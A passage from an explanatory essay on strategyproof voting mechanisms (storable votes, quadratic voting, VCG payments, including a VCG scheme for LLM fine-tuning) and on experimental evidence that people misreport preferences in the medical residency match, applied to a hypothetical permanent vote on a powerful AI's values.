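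This experiment spread the budget over time, which a freeze would rule out because there would be no later votes. Organisers could still link many questions in one sitting, and this might work better. Some participants called strong preferences weak because they were afraid of running out of claims, and people who could see every question at once would not have that worry. Repetition without a budget did little to make people honest. In pairs that stayed together for all 40 rounds, people admitted weak preferences only 11.6% of the time.

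If Ana makes a false claim about question 2, she loses influence over question 1. If both answers last forever, the horizon factor multiplies her gain and her loss equally, so permanence does not change how the two compare.

The assumption that preferences are independent is a bigger problem. Somebody who cares strongly about how an AI treats scripture probably also cares strongly about blasphemy, religious schools and prayer. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that linking achieves nothing if a person's preferences are perfectly correlated across questions, because she has nothing to trade. They say that weaker correlation affects only how quickly the results improve, but this requires the share of questions that a person feels strongly about to settle at a predictable level as organisers add more, which might not happen. If strong feelings on every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.1,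 a person would have to mislabel about 13 preferences out of 100 instead of four, and adding more questions would hardly reduce that share.

Organisers also need to know how common strong feelings are. Engelmann and Grimm point out that people have a reason to lie about this too, because a group would get a larger budget if it convinced the organisers that it cared deeply about almost everything. For votes between two people, Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest asking each to rank the questions by importance and settling ties in favour of whoever ranked the question higher. Organisers can use this method without knowing exactly how strong feelings are distributed. But neither a ranking nor an equal budget can reveal that one person cares more than another about everything.

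With three or more people, the mechanism also needs a safeguard that checks whether a group's reports are more correlated than independent preferences would be, and replaces suspicious reports with random ones. In a survey about an AI's values, this could discard the answers of a congregation whose members sincerely agreed.

### Storable votes

Jackson and Sonnenschein developed their mechanism after studying *storable votes*, a simpler system that the economist Alessandra Casella proposed. Each voter has one regular vote on every question and some bonus votes to use wherever they like. The side with more votes wins each question.

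Suppose the 60 supporters of X and the 40 supporters of Y from the earlier example also vote on a second question, and everyone has one bonus vote.

| Question | Each of the 60 prefers | Each of the 40 prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, by 1 | Y, by 5 |
| 2 | P, by 3 | Q, by 1 |

Under majority voting, X and P win, for a total welfare of 60 + 180 = 240. If everyone uses the bonus vote on the question they care about more, Y beats X by 80 votes to 60 and P beats Q by 120 to 40. Total welfare rises to 200 + 180 = 380.

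However, the 60 could do better by exploiting P's large lead. If 21 of them moved their bonus votes to question 1, X would win by 81 to 80 and P would still win by 99 to 40. Bonus votes therefore reflect how close people expect each contest to be as well as how strongly they feel. No one person could change either result here, but an organised bloc could, and it would learn from an opinion poll where to send its votes.

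In *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), groups of two, three or six students voted on two or three proposals in a row. Nearly all the students used more votes when they had more money at stake, although few followed the theoretical strategy exactly. On average, they achieved 93% of the available gain over ordinary voting.

That gain depended heavily on the number of voters. Casella and colleagues used a scale on which 0% means deciding every disagreement at random and 100% means always choosing the side with more at stake in total. Storable votes raised the score by 38 points in groups of two, where ordinary votes often tie, and by 4 points in groups of six, but lowered it by 3 points in groups of three. In a group of three, a voter with votes left over can outvote the other two on the last proposal without caring more about it than they do.

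Casella's original example was the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, whose members could save votes from one meeting for a later one. Under a freeze, people could only move votes between questions on the same ballot. Storable votes also have a weaker guarantee than linked decisions. The theory predicts higher welfare than under majority voting in many settings but not all, and the placement of bonus votes is not strategyproof.

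### Quadratic voting

In *quadratic voting*, people buy votes, and casting V votes on a question costs V² units. One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

Because V votes cost V² dollars, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose a voter would pay u dollars to get her way and thinks that each vote raises her chance of winning by p. Another vote is worth pu dollars to her and costs about 2V, so she stops buying when V = pu/2. If p is 1 in 1,000, somebody who would pay $2,000 for X buys one vote for $1, and somebody who would pay $10,000 for Y buys five for $25. The 60 supporters of X then cast 60 votes and the 40 supporters of Y cast 200, so Y wins.

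Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl analysed quadratic voting for a single yes-or-no decision. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (Casella and Sanchez, 2018) explains that the result approaches the greatest possible total welfare as the number of voters grows, provided that their preferences are independent. This guarantee is approximate for any finite electorate. It also does not make the system strategyproof, because a voter still has a reason to buy fewer votes when she thinks the result is certain.

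If the result is permanent and everyone has the same horizon factor, all stakes rise in proportion and the same side wins. But people differ in patience, and for the same p and the same yearly preference, somebody with a horizon factor of 100 would buy 20 times as many votes as somebody with a factor of 5. A vote with a permanent result would favour people who care about the distant future. It would also favour the rich, because they can give up more money for the same preference.

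Organisers can remove the advantage of wealth by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across many questions. With 100 credits, a person could cast ten votes on one question, five on each of four, or one on each of 100. *Voting Squared*, a 2015 law article, presents quadratic voting as a remedy for the tyranny of the majority that avoids the gridlock supermajority rules can cause, and covers how political institutions could adopt it. But credits measure only which questions matter most to each person. If there were only one question, everyone would spend all their credits on it and the 60 would outvote the 40.

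In 2018, Casella and Sanchez knew of no rigorous proof that quadratic voting with credits works well across several questions. Their online appendix gives a simple model in which it does, as long as voters believe that each extra vote has the same effect. The example with two questions shows how it can fail without that belief. If everybody has 100 credits and casts votes in proportion to how strongly they feel, Y beats X by about 392 votes to 190. But if the 60 divide their credits evenly between the two questions, they cast about 424 votes on each and win both, because the 40 can cast at most 400 on either.

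Casella and Sanchez also compared the two systems in a survey of Californians on four policy proposals, with 306 people using storable votes and 313 using a simplified form of quadratic voting. Each person divided 100 points among the proposals to show how much each one mattered. Both systems gave the same four results as majority voting would have. In 10,000 simulated electorates drawn from each group, both systems produced higher average welfare than majority voting. Quadratic voting produced the larger gain, but also more cases in which a minority won even though the majority cared more in total. At the end of the survey, about 10% of people changed how they had used their votes after seeing an earlier poll, but the changes largely cancelled out.

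### Paying for harm to others

Another approach, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each person for the harm that their report does to everyone else. People state how much money each option is worth to them, and the organisers adopt the option with the highest total.

| Person | Value of a strict rule | Value of a lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $50 | $0 |
| Ben | $0 | $20 |
| Cara | $0 | $20 |

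The strict rule wins by $50 to $40. Without Ana, the lenient rule would have won and given Ben and Cara $40 between them, so Ana pays $40 and comes out $10 ahead. She would pay the same if she claimed $500, because her payment depends only on the others' reports. If Ben claims $35 instead of $20, the lenient rule wins by $55 to $50. But the others would have gained $50 without him and now gain only Cara's $20, so he must pay the $30 difference for a rule worth $20 to him.

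Under VCG, a person's own benefit minus her payment equals everyone's total benefit minus an amount she cannot influence. She therefore does best when the total is as high as possible, and an honest report lets the organisers find the option that achieves this. This makes VCG exactly strategyproof, so freezing the AI's values gives no single person an incentive to lie.

However, it makes the payments much larger. With a horizon factor of 20, the strict rule would be worth $1,000 to Ana, and she would have to pay $800. If she had only $600, she could not take part on these terms. The proof assumes that people can pay and that a dollar always matters equally to them, which is unrealistic when the stakes are high.

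The mechanism also equates welfare with willingness to pay. A billionaire who would give $1 million to satisfy a mild preference would outweigh 9,999 people who would each give $100 to prevent a serious harm. If the result were permanent, the distribution of wealth on one date would influence an AI's values forever. People who were poor then could not buy influence later, and future generations could not bid at all.

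Somebody must also receive the money. If Ana's $40 went to Ben and Cara in amounts that depended on their reports, they might lie to get more. *One Man, One Bid* (2016) proposes a related system in which people buy votes at a quadratic price and each person receives the average of what the others paid. All the money then goes back to the voters, but the outcome is fully efficient only in the limit as the number of voters grows.

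### Payments in AI training

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts VCG to language models. It considers a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores possible responses. The company then trains the model to maximise the groups' total benefit, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

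Without payments, a group gains by lying in most circumstances. It can claim to like its least favourite response even less than it does, which makes the trained model less likely to give that response. Sun and colleagues therefore charge each group for the benefit that the others lose because of its report, after allowing for the penalty. Each group then does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly, whatever the other groups report. For the most common training methods, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy can differ from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

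The guarantee becomes approximate if the company measures preferences with error. If its estimate of a group's score for any response is wrong by at most η, a group of w members can gain at most 2wη by misreporting its preferences. A freeze would multiply this gain too.

Calculating exact payments takes a lot of computation because the company has to train an extra model for every group to find out what would have happened without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could compare the final model with versions saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but makes the guarantee inexact. Or it could train the extra models for a shorter time, which keeps honesty optimal but may leave the company owing money to some groups.

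The payments were tested using versions of Llama-2 7B, a small language model. In one test, an invented group that wanted harmless responses competed with another that wanted funny ones. Either group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or claiming to dislike what the other wanted. With payments, honesty was the best of the strategies tested. The test covered only these two kinds of lie and a limited set of blended models.

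This method works only when the training goal adds the groups' benefits together, so it cannot be used with MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to help the worst-off group. Sun and colleagues also describe related payment schemes. One, by Duetting and colleagues, responds consistently to higher bids but does not address lies about preferences, and another is designed for advertising auctions.

Hospitals that already share the cost of a model might accept such charges, but charging all of humanity for a say in an AI's permanent values would be much harder to justify.

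### False identities and collusion

All these systems assume that each participant is one person acting alone. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examines quadratic voting when that assumption fails, as it often does in online organisations that vote with cryptocurrency tokens. A person with w tokens in one account gets √w votes. If she splits them among n accounts, she gets n√(w/n) = √(nw) votes, which is √n times as many. With 100 tokens, she could cast ten votes from one account, 20 from four accounts or 100 from 100 accounts.

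If organisers gave every account its own credits, a fake account would be even more valuable. Ten accounts with 100 credits each could cast 100 votes on one question, ten times as many as an honest person could. The organisers would have to check identities, as they would under majority voting.

Real people can get a similar discount by cooperating. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls collusion the most concerning disadvantage of quadratic voting. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people who cast one vote each need only ten credits in total. Two people with different goals can also trade votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that if each spends half of their credits on the other's favourite project, both projects get √2 times as many votes. If each person has 100 credits, each project gets about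 14 votes instead of ten.

Either partner could secretly break the deal, as with Ana and Ben's vote trade. An outsider might also pay people for their votes, and *DAO Decentralization* (2023) finds that quadratic voting can make such bribery cheaper.

VCG is just as vulnerable. Suppose Ben and Cara each claim that the lenient rule is worth $60 to them. The rule wins by $120 to $50. If either had stayed out, the other's $60 would still have beaten Ana's $50, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays anything. They get the rule they want, and Ana loses $50. Ben could do the same without Cara by registering twice. The guarantee that Sun and colleagues prove also covers only groups acting separately, so a hospital might gain by enrolling as two groups.

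The effort and expense of creating false identities, like those of organising a bloc, are easier to justify when the result is permanent. The people running the process would also have to find the false accounts before the result took effect.

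## The medical residency match: false answers where they cannot help

Nobody can gain by misreporting under a strategyproof mechanism, but people may misreport anyway because they misunderstand the rules or distrust the organisers. New doctors in the United States get their hospital training posts through such a mechanism. They rank programmes, the programmes rank them, and an algorithm assigns the places. In 2017, the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs the match, received 35,696 lists from applicants for 31,757 places.

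### How the match works

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara apply to three hospitals with one place each.

| Applicant | Ranking of hospitals | Hospital | Ranking of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City > Lake > Hill | City | Cara > Ben > Ana |
| Ben | City > Hill > Lake | Lake | Ana > Cara > Ben |
| Cara | Lake > City > Hill | Hill | Ana > Ben > Cara |

The algorithm, *deferred acceptance*, works in rounds. Applicants first apply to their top choices. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choices.

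1. Ana and Ben apply to City, and Cara applies to Lake. City keeps Ben and rejects Ana.
2. Ana applies to Lake, which prefers her to Cara and rejects Cara.
3. Cara applies to City, which prefers her to Ben and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to Hill. Everyone now has a place, so the assignments become final.

Ana loses nothing by trying for City first, because under deferred acceptance Lake accepts Cara only provisionally. If hospitals instead filled their places for good in each round, Lake would already have taken Cara by the time Ana applied there, and Ana would end up at Hill. She could then have done better by falsely ranking Lake first.

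Everyone else's rankings determine the menu of hospitals Ana could get, in this case Lake and Hill. Her own list cannot change the menu, and the match gives her the hospital she ranks highest from it. She therefore does best by ranking hospitals honestly, whatever the others do. The same is true of every applicant, although hospitals can sometimes gain by misreporting.

### Medical students who had just used the match

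Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, tested 1,714 graduating students from 25 American medical schools. The students had just submitted their real lists and did not yet know the results. Each applied to five imaginary programmes, knowing that the NRMP's algorithm would assign the places. The programmes paid gift cards worth $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50, and a student who got no place received $5. Every student had some chance at every programme, so any list that did not rank them from highest to lowest payment reduced the student's expected earnings.

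Even so, 23.3% submitted such a list. About two-thirds of them ranked all five programmes but in the wrong order, and most of the rest left some out. Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for honest students. Part of this gap arose because students with low imaginary test scores, which the researchers had assigned at random, had worse prospects and also misreported more. The share who misreported was 28.6% in the second-lowest tenth of scores and 14.0% in the second-highest. A low score therefore made students more likely to misreport, although honesty was the best strategy at every score.

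Students who did better on a reasoning test misreported less. Students who had taken advice from the NRMP's website were about 12 percentage points more likely to be honest, though this may be because careful students were more likely to read it. Advice from other students made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for other factors.

The gift cards were worth little compared with a medical career, but the students' mistakes in the experiment seem related to their real choices. Of those who admitted misreporting in the real match, 33.0% also misreported in the experiment, compared with 22.6% of the others. Rees-Jones had earlier surveyed students at 23 medical schools for *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* and found that 17% described their real lists as untruthful, including 5% who gave strategic reasons.

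### Applicants who turned down scholarships

Researchers can rarely spot a false ranking in a real match because they don't know what people truly prefer. Graduate programmes in psychology in Israel were an exception. Some offered the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions, and the largest paid slightly more than the country's median salary, so almost nobody could have preferred the place without one.

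Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place at a programme with funded places. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant either ranked an unfunded place above the funded one at the same programme or left the funded one out. Applicants were told in every email and letter about the match that false rankings could only hurt them. The true share of lists with false rankings was probably higher, because this test detects only one kind.

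Hassidim and colleagues estimate that between 3 and 10 of 130 misreporters missed a scholarship they would have won if they had reported truthfully. That count of 130 leaves out the earlier lists of people who applied in both years. Applicants whom no programme would accept were more than twice as likely to misreport as the rest.

### Parents ranking schools

Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found far more misreporting when they tested the same algorithm on 108 parents in Essex (*Experimental School Choice with Parents*). The parents ranked seven imaginary schools that paid between £2 and £55. Only 26% ranked them honestly, although 88% had passed a quiz on how the algorithm worked. No false ranking got a parent a better school. Misreporting left 13% of the parents with a worse one and made no difference to the others who did it.

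These parents had less training than the medical students, and had to put seven options in exactly the right order. They also saw how many other people most wanted each school, which may have tempted them to avoid popular ones. Even so, of the 24 parents whose high priority guaranteed them a place at their favourite school, only one made the most obvious mistake of not ranking it first.

Larger payments did not clearly increase honesty. Among students who faced the same stakes as the parents, 26% were honest, compared with 18% of those who faced half those stakes, a difference that was not statistically significant.

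### Why people misreport anyway

A person can understand each step of an algorithm without seeing that honesty is the best strategy. In a 2014 survey of the Israeli applicants, 18% said there was a strategic advantage in ranking programmes that were more likely to admit them, even though the question reminded them that there was none. Most of them could not explain what the advantage was.

Some ranking errors are not strategic. In *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, Hakimov and Khanna (2026) gave 810 students a formula for the value of 27 university programmes, which differed in university, subject and tuition fee. One group was paid only for ranking the programmes accurately but still made many mistakes, especially when the value of one feature depended on another. Other groups ranked programmes to compete for places, and the highest-scoring applicants got first pick from their lists. The competing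 students who ranked all 27 programmes made even more errors, which suggests that some of them wrongly thought they could gain by misreporting.

The experiment with medical students could not show whether distrust mattered, because 97.3% trusted the NRMP to run the algorithm honestly and there were too few doubters to compare. Parents in Denver and New Orleans were more sceptical. In interviews cited by Hassidim and colleagues, many had heard that they should rank schools honestly, but few trusted this advice. *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* distinguishes two doubts students may have: whether the organisers calculated the match correctly, and whether they used the promised procedure at all.

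Advisers can also be wrong. Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked the medical students what advice they had received about the real match, and many of the recommended strategies were misguided. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) reports that 63% of 140 students at one medical school said their perceived competitiveness would have at least a moderate influence on their rankings. These students may well pass the idea on.

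A false ranking might also serve a purpose that the theory leaves out. Someone who expects City to reject her may rank Lake first to avoid the disappointment of missing her first choice. If she minds that disappointment enough, her ranking is not a mistake. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested for this motive by asking a random half of the students where they expected to match and reminding them of their answer before they submitted their lists, but the reminder had no significant effect. The Israeli applicants most often explained their choices by saying that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve their chances, which suggests misunderstanding more than fear of disappointment.

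### Obvious strategyproofness

The economist Shengwu Li proposed that some strategyproof mechanisms are easier to understand than others because people don't have to work through what everyone else might do. He illustrated the difference with two auctions.

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If Ana values a painting at $10, she should bid $10. A bid of $12 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $10 and $12, and she then pays more than the painting is worth to her. But to see this, she has to compare her two bids against each possible rival bid. If she only compares the outcomes each bid could lead to, bidding $12 can seem better, because it might win her the painting for $1 while an honest bid might win her nothing.

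In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. At $8, Ana gets nothing if she quits, and she can do no worse by staying in until $10. Once the price passes $10, she can only lose by staying. Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at the first point where any other strategy differs from it, its worst possible result is at least as good as the other's best. A mechanism is *obviously strategyproof* if honesty is obviously dominant.

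According to the blog post *Shengwu Li, Obviously* (2016), people generally know not to overbid in ascending auctions, but bid both too high and too low in sealed ones. The reason for the difference is less certain. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, who discuss the same contrast in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, repeated Li's experiment with intermediate kinds of auction. They found no significant effect from letting people bid as the price rose, the feature that makes honesty obvious in Li's sense. Other features, such as watching the price climb or seeing rivals drop out, may matter more.

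Taking turns is an obviously strategyproof way to assign places. Each person chooses from whatever is left and gets it immediately. Hakimov and Khanna found that people who took turns chose more accurately than even the group paid only for accuracy. This may be partly because picking one option is easier than ranking 27. The residency match cannot work this way because its results must be *stable*, meaning that no applicant and programme would both rather have each other than their assigned matches. Rees-Jones and Skowronek note that no obviously strategyproof mechanism can guarantee stability.

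Simpler forms did not make people's answers more accurate. Hakimov and Khanna let some participants rank universities, subjects and fees separately, and a computer combined their answers. These participants were less accurate overall than those who ranked all 27 programmes, and they were no more accurate even when the combining rule matched their preferences exactly. A survey that asked people to rank an AI's frankness, warmth and caution separately could have the same problem.

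Better explanations look more promising. Hakimov and Khanna cite experiments in which people ranked more honestly after a simpler description of the mechanism, and others in which it mattered whether the description made clear that honesty was the best strategy. AI systems might also help by explaining the rules. *Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes an experiment designed to test this.

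People who rank options honestly may not understand that honesty is their best strategy, since ranking by preference is also the natural thing to do. Guillen and Veszteg (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, therefore designed reversed mechanisms in which the best strategy is to rank the options from worst to best. Organisers of a freeze would not mind if people were honest out of habit, but people might abandon the habit if they thought such an important vote must reward a cleverer answer.

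### Understanding and trust in a permanent vote

Most strategyproof methods that organisers could use to record an AI's values are not obviously strategyproof. Even a majority vote between two options fails Li's test, because a voter's favourite might lose if she votes for it and win if she votes against it, depending on how others vote. Few people would find such a vote confusing, so a method can fail the test and still be easy to understand. The median and the random draw would need more explanation.

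Organisers could make a random draw obviously strategyproof by choosing a person first and then asking what she wants, because she would get the outcome she named. But the organisers would learn nothing about anyone else's values, and anyone who knew she had been chosen could bribe or threaten her.

A freeze makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose five people whose ideal levels of frankness are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 vote under a median rule, but the person at 5 thinks the organisers will use the average. She reports 2, which would bring the average down to 5. Instead, the median falls from 5 to 4. If she loses 1 unit of utility a year for each point between the result and her ideal, she loses 20 units under a freeze with a horizon factor of 20.

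She would have more reason to study the rules than in a yearly vote, but the Israeli applicants had strong reasons too, and about a fifth still misreported. Unlike voters in a freeze, they also benefited from a match that takes place every year, which lets organisers improve their explanations and advisers learn from earlier results. Organisers of a freeze could hold mock votes and show people how different answers would have changed the result, but the parents in Essex show that passing a quiz is not enough.

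Mistaken answers might not cancel out. In the match, people who think they are unlikely to get what they want are the most likely to misreport. If the same were true of a vote on values, people with unpopular views might choose a more popular option even under a rule that made this pointless, and the record would undercount the people who held those views. The organisers would struggle to detect this, because no question about values has an answer as predictable as whether someone wants a scholarship.

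Trust would also be harder to earn in a freeze. Schools can publish the lowest score they accepted, which lets applicants check their own results without seeing anyone else's list. A voter in a freeze could not check the count from the outcome, since everyone would get the same one. She would need other proof that the organisers had counted correctly, and would have to trust them to adopt the result as promised.

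The match is an imperfect guide to a vote on a powerful AI's values because it gives each applicant her own place. An applicant's list can decide where she spends the next few years, but one answer among billions would almost never change the AI's values, so voters might take less care. Applicants also have little reason to care where strangers train. Voters would have a stake in each other's answers, which would give them reasons to exaggerate, protest or organise that applicants rarely have.
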